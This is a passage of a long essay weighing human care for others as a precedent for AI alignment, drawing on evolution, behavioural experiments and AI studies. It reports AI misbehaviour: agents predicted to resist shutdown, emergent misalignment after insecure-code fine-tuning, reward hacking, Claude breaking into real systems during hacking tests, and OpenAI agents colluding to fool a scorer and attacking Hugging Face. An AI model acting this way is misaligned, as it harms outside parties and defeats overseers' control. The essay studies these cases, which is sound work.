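Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their view, primates had a shortcut to empathy because their brains were so similar to their neighbours', AIs lack that shortcut, and kindness might not have evolved even in other living creatures. Aliens who became good at arithmetic before they lived in groups might have evolved instincts to value a relative who shared half their genes exactly four times as much as one who shared an eighth. They could form alliances with non-relatives by explicit agreement and never feel warmly towards them. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they think an AI is much less likely to care.

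Byrnes mentions evidence that concern for others isn't confined to primates. In one experiment, rats released other rats from a restraint, but only when they were on friendly terms. Rats and primates are both mammals, so they may have inherited the basis for this concern from a common ancestor rather than evolving it separately. Byrnes also allows for a simpler explanation, that rats just find the squeaks of a happy rat rewarding.

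According to Yudkowsky and Soares, human concern for others also depends on accidents of culture. They credit the end of slavery partly to the Christian belief that God made everyone and that all are equal before him, and they doubt that every possible history would have led people to the same point. Christians themselves, however, kept slaves for most of the religion's history. The idea of universal concern has also arisen more than once. Followers of the Chinese philosopher Mozi taught impartial concern for all people several centuries before Christianity, and early Buddhists extended compassion to animals. But these ideas all arose in human brains, so their recurrence is weak evidence about other kinds of mind.

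They conclude that developers can't simply raise an AI like a child. Human upbringing works because of how it interacts with a human brain, and a different brain would react differently at every step.

Turner had already answered part of this. Evolution might produce quite different values if it ran again, but nobody plans to rerun it. Developers could instead copy the process that worked in humans, which is no harder to copy for having been unlikely to evolve. The contingency of human values is a strong objection to the expectation that kindness will appear by itself as machines get smarter, but a weaker objection to copying the mechanism on purpose, provided that somebody understands the mechanism and chooses to use it. So far Byrnes has a sketch of it, and the leading AI companies mostly train language models in other ways.

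Yudkowsky and Soares regard the wide range of human values as a bad sign, because engineers want the same result every time. Pope finds it encouraging, because he thinks people wouldn't differ so much if they were already as kind as this way of forming values can make them. Finding the kindest person in a thousand takes about as much selection as choosing the better half of a group ten times in a row, which is very little by the standards of machine learning. Pope may well be right that there is room for improvement, but to choose the better half each time, a developer needs a test that an insincere candidate can't pass.

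### Minds made from human writing

Language models already have a good deal in common with humans, as Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, discussed in a December 2025 talk. Unlike early animals, which had no concept of fitness, a model trained on much of what people have written has concepts of honesty, harm and kindness, and training can attach its motives to them. Developers also train it to play a helpful character, drawing on the many people described in its training data. Carlsmith thinks AI psychology could turn out more human than its hardware suggests.

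Some go further and say that people's moral writing is better than their conduct. Someone who ignores beggars may still write movingly about charity. A machine that learned its values from books, and acted on them, could then be kinder than a machine with a perfect copy of human instincts.

A model that learns about kind motives from human writing would still have to act on them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk, and it can likewise predict the words of kind people without being kind. The training text includes the words of liars, bullies and murderers, which a good predictor must also be able to continue. Human writing therefore gives a model material for both kind and cruel motives. Which of these guide its actions depends on later training, and on whether the helpful character is closer to the system's real motives or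 to a part it plays.

Carlsmith complains that some pessimists count AIs' strange behaviour as evidence but not their good behaviour. Many people became more worried that AIs would be alien when Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot, behaved strangely in 2023. By the same reasoning, they should have become somewhat less worried each time a later chatbot behaved well. This is correct, but good behaviour is weaker evidence if a system that only imitates kindness would behave the same way.

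### Whether safe AI needs human values

Carlsmith mainly asks whether it matters if AI motives are alien. He summarizes the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* roughly as follows. Current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives. The world such an AI would like best would be worthless to humans. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over and create the world it likes best. So building a superintelligent AI with current methods leads to a worthless world.

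He regards this as a new version of an older argument, the fragility of value, which holds that even a small error in an AI's values is fatal. For example, an AI with unlimited power that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the universe with repetitions of a single pleasant moment.

Both versions assume that the AI will become what Carlsmith calls a "dictator of the universe." He agrees that it would be very hard to build one that anybody could trust, but he wouldn't trust a human in that position either. Human-like values are therefore not sufficient for safety. He also doubts that they are necessary, because an AI could have odd tastes and still follow instructions, refuse to take part in serious wrongdoing, and be "corrigible," which means letting people correct it or shut it down.

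He compares alien motives to the way computers recognise images. Researchers can slightly alter a photograph of a gorilla so that a program labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make. The program evidently doesn't see as people do, but it still labels most new photographs correctly. An alien mind will behave strangely in *some* new situations. But it takes further argument to show that these will include the situations that matter most, and that the mind will try to seize power in them.

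One audience member suggested that a capable AI differs from an image program, which only reacts to the picture it is given, because the AI will search through a huge number of possible plans for the best one. Two people who agree about every ordinary choice may disagree sharply about which possible world is best, and a thorough search will find the cases where they differ. Carlsmith accepted that this is a good reason for concern, but replied that some principles don't tell a mind to maximize anything. An honest person, for example, refuses to lie even if one lie now would prevent five later. If an AI refused to resist shutdown in the same way, a slightly wrong idea of what counts as resisting might do little harm. But if it also cared a great deal about some distant result, it could look for a plan that its principles had failed to rule out, and Carlsmith admitted that these principles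 would need to cover enough of the alternatives.

Carlsmith's case also depends on how quickly AI changes, and is strongest for AIs not much more capable than those people have already tested. His example is a digital copy of a human brain. Its makers could get to know it well and then trust it with an important job, but it would be foolish to give it an untested intelligence-enhancing drug on the same day. Another questioner thought the AI industry was heading for something similar, with companies racing to put a new design in charge weeks after inventing it. Carlsmith agreed that this would be frightening.

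He also sees a drawback in human-likeness. Developers copy AIs, retrain them, test them under false pretences and switch them off, and a person would have good reason to resent this. A system that had learned its character from human writing might react the same way. An alien mind that did not object to being switched off could be safer in this respect.

### A mother and her baby

Hinton thinks people won't be able to keep control of machines smarter than themselves, so they should build machines that care about people. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he predicted that intelligent AI agents would soon want to stay alive and gain more control (Fortune, 2025). He said the only existing example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother controlled by her baby. He argued that developers should therefore give AI something like maternal instincts,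 because AI that didn't parent people would replace them.

Hinton also answered the worry that a superintelligence might rewrite its own instincts. In Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he says that most AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. A loving mother would indeed refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child. But a machine would have the same reason to protect any goal, including a bad one, so the argument helps only if developers get the instinct right before the machine can protect it. TechCentral.ie quotes Hinton as saying that an assistant is someone you can fire, but "you can't fire your mother". He meant this as an advantage, but it would be a serious defect for Carlsmith, who wants AIs that people can correct.

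The example is better evidence of care than of control. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it can't choose where the family lives or stop her from giving it medicine. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes one of Hinton's slides as saying that such AIs would want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential." Those people might be very well looked after, but they would no longer decide their own future. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed with Hinton that week and said that AI should preserve human dignity and agency.

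Mothers care for their babies, but adult children also look after parents with dementia, and some people arrange much of their day around a cat. The cat is the most useful example here because, like an AI and a person, a cat and its owner are not related. Hamilton's rule easily explains a mother's care for her baby because they share genes, but it doesn't explain the owner's care for the cat in the same way. The owner probably cares because instincts that evolved for babies also respond to other small creatures with large eyes. So care can extend beyond the relationship that produced it, at least in a brain that already has the instincts.

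TechCentral.ie's writer calls Hinton's mother metaphor sexist because it treats care as feminine and takes self-sacrifice for granted. Fathers, adoptive parents and nurses also look after people less capable than themselves, so Hinton could make the same argument without referring to mothers. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had long proposed something similar. In his proposal, engineers build AI that can pursue only the objectives people give it, within limits that include empathy and submission to humans. Hinton doesn't believe submission will work.

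The largest gap in Hinton's proposal is technical. Entrepreneur reported that he didn't know how to give an AI maternal instincts, and he told his audience in Toronto that the idea was the best he could do so far. He was still making the comparison in October 2026, when he said that humanity would be "toast" unless AIs cared about people. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) noted that nobody had shown how to make them care. Mothers prove that a mind can care for a weaker one. Byrnes is trying to find out how, and Hinton's proposal depends on that work succeeding.

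### One species, two standards

Suppose a woman gives one of her kidneys to a stranger. Most people would admire her, though by the standard of fitness she has made a mistake, since she takes on a risk for someone who is hardly related to her and will probably never help her in return. A pessimist can cite her as proof that an optimizing process may produce a mind that ignores what the process selected for, and an optimist as proof that a mind can learn to care about someone who has no power over it. Both are right, because the pessimist is judging her by the training criterion, which here is fitness, and the optimist by human morality.

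Optimists most want AI to have the kind of care that humans show for strangers and weaker creatures, but that care is also some of the clearest evidence that human goals differ from genetic fitness. A mother's love for her baby mostly serves her fitness too, but people have no reason to expect an AI to regard them as its children. An AI could come to care about people because its developers aimed for that and succeeded, or because they aimed for something else and were lucky.

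People who say that humanity turned out well are using human values to judge human values. Aliens who calculated kinship exactly when deciding whom to help would think it absurd to give a kidney to a stranger, and would be just as satisfied with how they had turned out. Almost any species able to judge its own values would approve of them, so humanity's approval of its own values is poor evidence that the process that shaped it tends to produce good ones.

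The human example still has some value as evidence, because people don't approve of everything about themselves. They condemn cruelty and slavery, and as Berg says, they criticize the same instincts they use to judge. The fact that people often care about one another also doesn't depend on anyone's approval, and aliens could confirm it by watching.

With AI, humans would be judging a mind other than their own, so the AI's approval of its own values would not reassure them. In this respect developers are like parents, who want a child to share certain values and can be disappointed. Parents usually get much of what they want, but their child has a brain built like theirs. The same upbringing can have very different results with a different kind of brain, as the Kelloggs found when they raised the chimpanzee Gua.

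## How robust human care is

The human precedent helps optimists only if human care is robust, meaning that it continues to guide what people do in conditions very different from those in which they learned it. A child who shares her sweets while her mother is watching, for example, may keep them all once her mother leaves the room. Similar behaviour from a powerful AI under supervision would not be a good reason to trust it. For AI, the conditions that matter most are a lack of supervision, dealings with strangers, temptation, power over others and changes of belief.

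Researchers mostly measure how people behave, and people behave well not only out of care but also out of habit, fear of punishment or a wish to think well of themselves. These other motives can be as useful as care while they last, but they may fail in different situations than care does.

### Without supervision

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let diplomats at the United Nations in New York ignore parking tickets. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel counted more than 150,000 unpaid tickets over five years. Kuwait's diplomats left about 250 each per year, while Sweden's and Canada's left none. When the city began taking away offenders' diplomatic number plates, violations fell by about 98%. So some diplomats obeyed the rule without enforcement, and most of the others stopped breaking it once the city enforced it.

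The dictator game is a more direct test of generosity. One player receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of 616 versions of the experiment and found that people gave away 28% on average. More than a third gave nothing, about one in six split the money equally, and one in twenty gave it all away. In the related ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. A 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues found that the average offer in that game was 40%. On these figures, people give about 70% as much when the stranger can't retaliate as they offer when the stranger can.

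But players in the dictator game know that a researcher will look at the results. In the 1990s, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues arranged the game so that even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what, and giving fell by about half. In 2006, Jason Dana and colleagues let dictators either play with ten dollars or leave with nine, in which case the other person would never hear about the game. About a third took the nine dollars, though they could have kept all ten by playing and giving nothing. They evidently didn't want to disappoint someone who knew about the choice, but were content to leave that person with nothing if the person never found out.

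Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer went further in 2013 by hiding the experiment from some participants. At bus stops in Las Vegas, a man who said he was leaving town gave people his casino chips while another stranger stood nearby. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment shared any chips with the stranger. The laboratory results therefore probably exaggerate how much people give to strangers when nobody has suggested giving.

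### Toward strangers

Children start helping strangers very early. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 infants aged 18 months on ten tasks with a man they had just met. In one task he dropped a marker and reached for it in vain, and in another he bumped into a closed cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Each task had a control version with no problem to solve, such as one where he threw the marker on the floor on purpose. Twelve infants saw each version of a task.

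In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the adult needed help than when he didn't. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. They got no reward or praise, and 84% of the time they helped within ten seconds, before he had looked at them or said anything. However, helping took almost no effort, and "at least once" is a low standard when each child saw five problems.

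Three young chimpanzees raised by humans also helped, though only by fetching things that were out of reach. *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) later found that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, whether or not they got a reward. Some of the basis for helping may therefore be older than human culture, which makes it less likely that culture alone could produce helping in a machine. *The roots of human altruism* (2009) adds that rewards make infants less inclined to help, but that reputation and the hope of favours in return help sustain altruism in older children and adults.

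Adults often help strangers too, even at some risk. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander intervened. A crowd needs only one person willing to do so, so the share of individuals who would intervene could be lower. Help that requires a much greater sacrifice is rare. In the United States, only a few hundred living people a year give a kidney without choosing who will get it.

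### Under temptation

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested honesty by handing in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, a research assistant walked into a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public building, told an employee that he had found the wallet outside, and left without giving his name. Each wallet was transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held $13.45, adjusted for local prices.

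Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The pattern held in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger. Of 299 non-experts the researchers asked, 64% predicted that honesty would fall as the sum rose, and 18% predicted that it would rise. Among 279 leading economists, 29% correctly predicted a rise.

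Fear of getting caught explained little, since security cameras and bystanders made no meaningful difference to the pattern. Care for the owner explained part of the honesty. Including a key, which is valuable only to its owner, raised the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points. But people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Cohn and colleagues conclude that the wish not to see oneself as a thief can grow faster than the temptation to keep the money. That wish protects against dishonesty, but it might not stop someone who has found a flattering way to describe what they are doing.

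The employees were at work, where many would have had a duty to deal with lost property. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost wallet found honesty* points out that they had also just watched someone else hand the wallet in, which may have encouraged them to be honest. Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, though email was a better measure in some countries than in others. When Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China in 2023, about as few employees sent emails as before, but many kept the wallet safe for the owner to collect.

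Dictator games also show that people dislike taking. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined 39 experiments and found that dictators leave the other player with more when the money starts out as that player's and the dictators decide how much to take. Yet having the option to take can make people less generous. In a 2007 experiment by John List, about 70% of dictators gave something when they could only give or keep. The share fell to 35% when they could also take a dollar from the other person, and to 10% when they could take five. Engel had found no significant effect of such an option, but Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann reanalysed his data in 2014 and found a clear one. Much apparent generosity may thus be an effort to avoid choosing the meanest option available. This is worrying for an AI that could think of many more options than its designers did.

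### With power

Some famous evidence that power corrupts has not held up. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, but in 2019 Thibault Le Texier used the experiment's archives to show that the experimenters had coached the guards. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had just recalled having power were worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. Laboratories at 20 universities repeated one of their experiments and found no effect.

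Wealth doesn't seem to make people callous either. James Andreoni and colleagues deliberately misdelivered envelopes to rich and poor households in a Dutch city, and the rich returned more of them. The researchers attributed this gap to the pressures of poverty and found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others.

In experiments, people given real power over money have behaved worse. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let some of their 478 participants decide their own and their followers' earnings. These leaders could enrich themselves by choosing options that made the group as a whole poorer, and they did so more when they had more followers or more such options. In a second study, participants who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but power still made their behaviour worse over time.

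No ethical experiment can give one person complete power over another, but history has examples. The United States census of 1860 counted almost four million enslaved people and reported that owners had freed about 3,000 in a year, fewer than one in a thousand. Several states had by then restricted or banned freeing enslaved people, so some owners who wanted to do it couldn't, but slaveholders dominated the legislatures that passed those laws.

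The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that received orders in July 1942 to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in Poland. The commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once, though more dropped out as the killing went on. Most were middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, and nobody had picked them for cruelty. They were under orders and among comrades, so this is partly a case of obedience, but it still shows that ordinary people with families can kill the helpless.

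Power doesn't always have this effect. Parents have almost complete power over their young children for years, and most use it well. The effect depends greatly on how people regard those they have power over.

### Through changes of belief

An AI that keeps learning may change its mind about where its values came from. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what AI alignment can learn from arguments that question whether people should trust their values, given that those values evolved. An AI might similarly question the values it got from training. But people have known for sixty years that kin selection helps explain why parents love their children, and there is no sign that knowing this has stopped biologists from loving their children.

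Other abstract beliefs also seem to have little effect on conduct. Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined 145 experiments on belief in free will and found that reading that free will is an illusion can weaken the belief but has no reliable effect on behaviour. In a well-known earlier experiment, from 2008, people had cheated more after reading such a text. A 2024 meta-analysis by John Michael Kelly and colleagues found only a small correlation, about 0.06, between how religious people are and how helpfully they act when researchers measure their behaviour.

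Beliefs about who is an enemy are much more dangerous. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, a radio station urged Hutus to kill Tutsis. Hills blocked the signal in some villages, so David Yanagizawa-Drott could compare them with similar villages that received it. He attributed about a tenth of participation in the violence to the broadcasts, though other researchers dispute the estimate. An AI's care for people could similarly survive extensive philosophical reflection and still fail if the AI came to see them as a threat.

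### People who do not develop it

Some people never come to care much about anyone. Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of low empathy and remorse, usually with manipulative and impulsive behaviour. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined studies of 11,497 adults from the general population and estimated that 4.5% are psychopaths. The estimate was 1.2% in studies that used the standard clinical checklist, which requires an interview and a review of the person's records.

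Twin studies suggest that genes account for much of the variation in these traits. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. A simple estimate of heritability is therefore twice the difference between a trait's correlation in identical twins and its correlation in fraternal twins. If the correlations were 0.60 and 0.35, the estimate would be 2 × 0.25, or 50%. A 2019 review by Ashlee Moore and colleagues found heritability estimates between 36% and 67% for callous and unemotional traits.

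Upbringing matters as well. In a study of 561 adoptive families, Luke Hyde and colleagues found that children whose biological mothers were more antisocial tended to be more callous as toddlers. Frequent praise and encouragement from the adoptive mother weakened the link. So even among humans, similar treatment doesn't always lead children to care about others to a similar degree.

How much a 1.2% failure rate matters depends on how many separate chances there are to fail. A random group of a hundred adults has about a 70% chance of including at least one psychopath, but the others can usually contain the damage. A million copies of one AI model would be more like one person copied a million times, since a fault in one would probably be in all of them.

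### Equality, institutions and shared biology

One can read this record as good news. Most people treat strangers decently most of the time, often when nobody would punish them for doing otherwise, and people can even become more honest as temptation grows. But this decency may depend on conditions that need not hold for a far more capable AI, including rough equality of power, institutions that punish wrongdoing, and a biology that makes other people's pain unpleasant.

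The case for institutions is good, as the parking tickets suggest. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that norms and institutions make it "tolerably safe" for people to delegate work to one another. A company lets an accountant handle its money because the accountant has a reputation to lose, auditors check the books and courts punish fraud. AI agents work without most of these constraints. They also work too quickly and on too large a scale for people to follow, and increasingly on problems that their supervisors don't understand. The paper therefore calls for research on the weaknesses of human supervision, such as limited attention, biased judgement and disagreement about values. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal also by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, notes that human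 exchange involves "bidirectional accountability", with each side answerable to the other.

Some researchers propose aligning AI this way. According to ICML's summary of her talk, *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield says that societies align people by agreeing through social processes on which behaviour is acceptable, rather than by giving everyone the same innate preferences. People then adjust what they do. She wants AI agents that can take part in these processes. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) similarly recommends rules, feedback and constant monitoring, on the grounds that people have long governed self-interested agents this way.

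But institutions need someone able to enforce them. A comment in *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non AI agents* suggests that human institutions tend to be weak when their aims conflict with their stakeholders' shared interests. A government that turns on its whole population needs soldiers and officials from that population, and they may refuse. That possibility did not protect the people of Józefów, whose killers came from elsewhere. An AI that could do the soldiers' and officials' work would remove this protection for everyone.

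The evidence therefore supports the pessimistic reading better for an AI that people could no longer check, and the optimistic reading better for AIs that still work within human institutions. But the pessimists overstate the role of equality. People give to strangers who can't retaliate, and infants help adults without any apparent thought of return. These cases show that people can act out of care even when power is unequal, and in the milder tests a large share of them do. A few of the policemen refused immediately, so people can also refrain from harming those they regard as outsiders and have complete power over, but the historical cases give little reason to think this is common.

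None of these studies measures how reliable one person is over thousands of decisions, which someone handing control to a single AI would need to know. If a person resisted serious temptation 99.9% of the time, and each occasion were independent, they would have only a 37% chance of resisting a thousand times in a row. Real choices aren't independent, and someone with firm principles might never give in. But most people are never tested this way, because they get few opportunities to do anything terrible and others can usually stop them.

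Nobody has ever had superhuman abilities, so nobody knows how they would affect people's care for others. They might make kindness easier, because a person who had everything they needed and feared nobody would have less reason to hurt anyone. They might also remove the last checks on people who had only seemed kind. Absolute rulers such as Stalin are the nearest precedent, but they still needed other people to carry out their orders, and they still grew old and died.

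## What experiments and incidents with AI systems add

Writers on AI risk can now draw on some cases from AI systems as well as on apes, evolution and childhood. How much a case proves depends partly on how it came about. In an induced case, researchers arrange the training to make a failure likely so that they can study it. In an incidental case, an unintended failure occurs during training or testing. A deployed case involves a system that a company has released.

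Induced, incidental and deployed cases can each prove that something is possible. Induced cases are weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere, because researchers chose conditions that favour it, but they let researchers measure rates precisely and change one condition at a time. Incidental and deployed cases arise in ordinary work, but calculating a rate from them requires knowing how often nothing went wrong, and companies rarely publish that.

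### Agents that inherited their own rewards

An early simulation copied the arrangement behind human wants, in which evolution shapes the rewards and the rewards shape what an individual learns. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their simulated agents could eat, get hurt, reproduce and die. Each agent inherited two small neural networks, one that chose its actions and one that rated its situation as good or bad. During its life, the agent learned to repeat actions that improved the rating. Its only guide to what was good for it was the rating network, which it inherited, with mutations, from parents that had lived long enough to reproduce.

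Populations that could both learn and evolve were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations that could do only one. The later article *Learning and evolution* explains why an inherited rating might help. An individual's senses give it a huge amount of information, but only very indirect evidence of how well it is doing or what it should change. Evolution may be able to turn this information into a signal the individual can learn from.

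Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far beyond the original time limit. Once its members were born behaving well, selection did less to keep their ratings accurate, and some ratings drifted away from what helped the agents survive. So an artificial process that selects for survival can also produce learners with other standards. But Ackley and Littman designed the world, the networks and the learning method, so we can't tell from the simulation how common such drift is.

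### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built working versions of the problem that Hubinger and colleagues had illustrated with an imaginary maze with red doors. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the levels varied, but the coin was always at the far right, and the agent became good at the game. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

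The trained agent missed the coin less often than an agent would if it couldn't see the coin and only bumped into it by chance, so it was responding to the coin at least a little.

The coin had always been next to the end wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall or to go right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The agent's actions and its estimates therefore implied different goals, neither of which was the coin, although writers who ask what goal an AI has learned usually assume that it has only one.

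Another of their experiments is even closer to the imaginary maze. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the agent could not have learned from its training which they wanted.

Langosco and colleagues made the CoinRun agent much more likely to pursue the coin by putting it in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another solution, an agent that kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere. It pursued the coin correctly, though it never received reward information in those levels.

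Researchers induced these failures deliberately. The experiments show that a network can keep its skill but lose the intended goal, and they show how quickly the problem shrinks as training becomes more varied. The researchers knew to vary the coin's position because they had designed the test around it, but someone training an AI assistant has to guess which features of its training always happen to occur together.

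### Narrow training with wide effects

A game agent has no information about what its designers want, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training on such text doesn't prevent a different kind of failure. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In these examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to answer some unrelated questions by talking about harming people or taking over the world, which the examples never mentioned. They called this emergent misalignment.

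*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two of their controls. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational material. The flaws alone therefore did not cause the change, and it apparently mattered that the assistant was giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it, without saying it was insecure.

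How often the model gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. The rate was about 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had chosen in advance, it was 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). Either figure proves that emergent misalignment is possible, but only the 6% is a fair estimate of how often it occurred, and it applies to one model trained on thousands of bad examples.

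Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, where they found the effect again, and on 12 models with public weights. They trained two versions of each model, one on secure code and one on insecure code, and had both complete 240 unfinished sentences. One of these was about what the writer would do if someone betrayed them. One model's secure-code version wrote that it would "end the friendship," while its insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun.

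Another AI scored each completion from 0 to 10 for how well aligned it was. The researchers counted a model as affected if its insecure version scored significantly lower than its secure one. The comparison with the secure version matters because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour a little. They ran the comparison twice for each model, and only two of the 12 models were affected both times. The larger of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, lost about 3 points in one run and 4.4 in the other.

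Two in 12 is 17%, but most of the 12 models were small, and small models seldom showed the effect. Only three had more than 200 billion parameters. Two of those were affected in both runs and the third in one. A developer of very large models has more reason to worry than the 17% suggests, although three models are a tiny sample and two of them are versions of the same one.

Emergent misalignment can also result from reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, which found that training on examples of reward hacking can have this effect even if the examples contain nothing harmful. The effect was weak or absent in the two smaller models that Schreiber and Goldstein mention. In November 2025 Anthropic also reported that reward hacking had led to other bad behaviour in one of its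 studies. These findings are more relevant to everyday training, because few developers would deliberately teach a model to deceive users about code, but systems often discover reward hacks without being taught.

### Remedies for emergent misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of training for too long. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that wasn't measurably more misaligned than a matching model trained on secure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before the misalignment appeared. Seven runs produced misalignment. In five of them, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned, and in the other two it would have kept 75% and 87%.

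They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o in this way, so they made each training adjustment much smaller. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of its performance on the task.

A different method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples. The model can then treat that behaviour as something it does on request. Tan and colleagues used the method in 2025 to cut misaligned answers from about 20% to 3% in a smaller OpenAI model, but suitable prompts could bring much of the behaviour back.

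Early stopping may also leave some misalignment in place. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad answers, the early copy of one of their two most affected models behaved much like the fully trained one. Early stopping requires a test that detects the misalignment, so it works best on failures that developers already know how to look for.

### Automated researchers that repaired models

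A result from August 2026 supports the optimists even more strongly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to correct ten known failures in other models, including deception, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's rules. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them, and used the results to improve them.

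For each of the ten failures, the agents found fixes that worked without noticeably damaging the models' general abilities. The researchers then checked whether the agents had only trained the models to pass particular tests. The best methods still helped on tests the agents hadn't seen, and in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that these methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had practised on.

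On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. For example, if a model had started with 60 points out of 100, the automated researchers would have raised its score to 94 and the human researchers would have raised it to 68.

This is an induced case of success, since the researchers chose the failures and set out to correct them. It proves that training can reduce several kinds of misbehaviour and that the improvement can carry over to new tests and larger models. It doesn't show what share of all alignment failures developers can correct, because the researchers chose failures that public tests could already measure, and nobody could have run the same experiment on a failure that no test detects.

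### Four break-ins and 481 million transcripts

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside company that built the tests had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. The incidents are better evidence of how Claude acts when it believes its targets are simulated than of whether it would knowingly attack real ones.

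These cybersecurity incidents are unusual because Anthropic published how many transcripts it searched to find them. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents, or one for every 47,000 transcripts. A fourth turned up in August among transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, so it could have claimed a rate of one in 120 million.

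The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, and neither is wrong. Most of the 481 million transcripts presumably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything, so the lower rate mainly shows how rare the opportunity was. The rate of one in 47,000 is more useful for predicting what Claude would do with internet access, though it includes many tests in which the connection may not have worked. Both rates also depend on how the transcripts were searched. In the search of the 481 million, a simpler scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude itself then reviewed.

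### The agents that worked together

A much larger incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company investigating it and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, each meant to work alone. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. They worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

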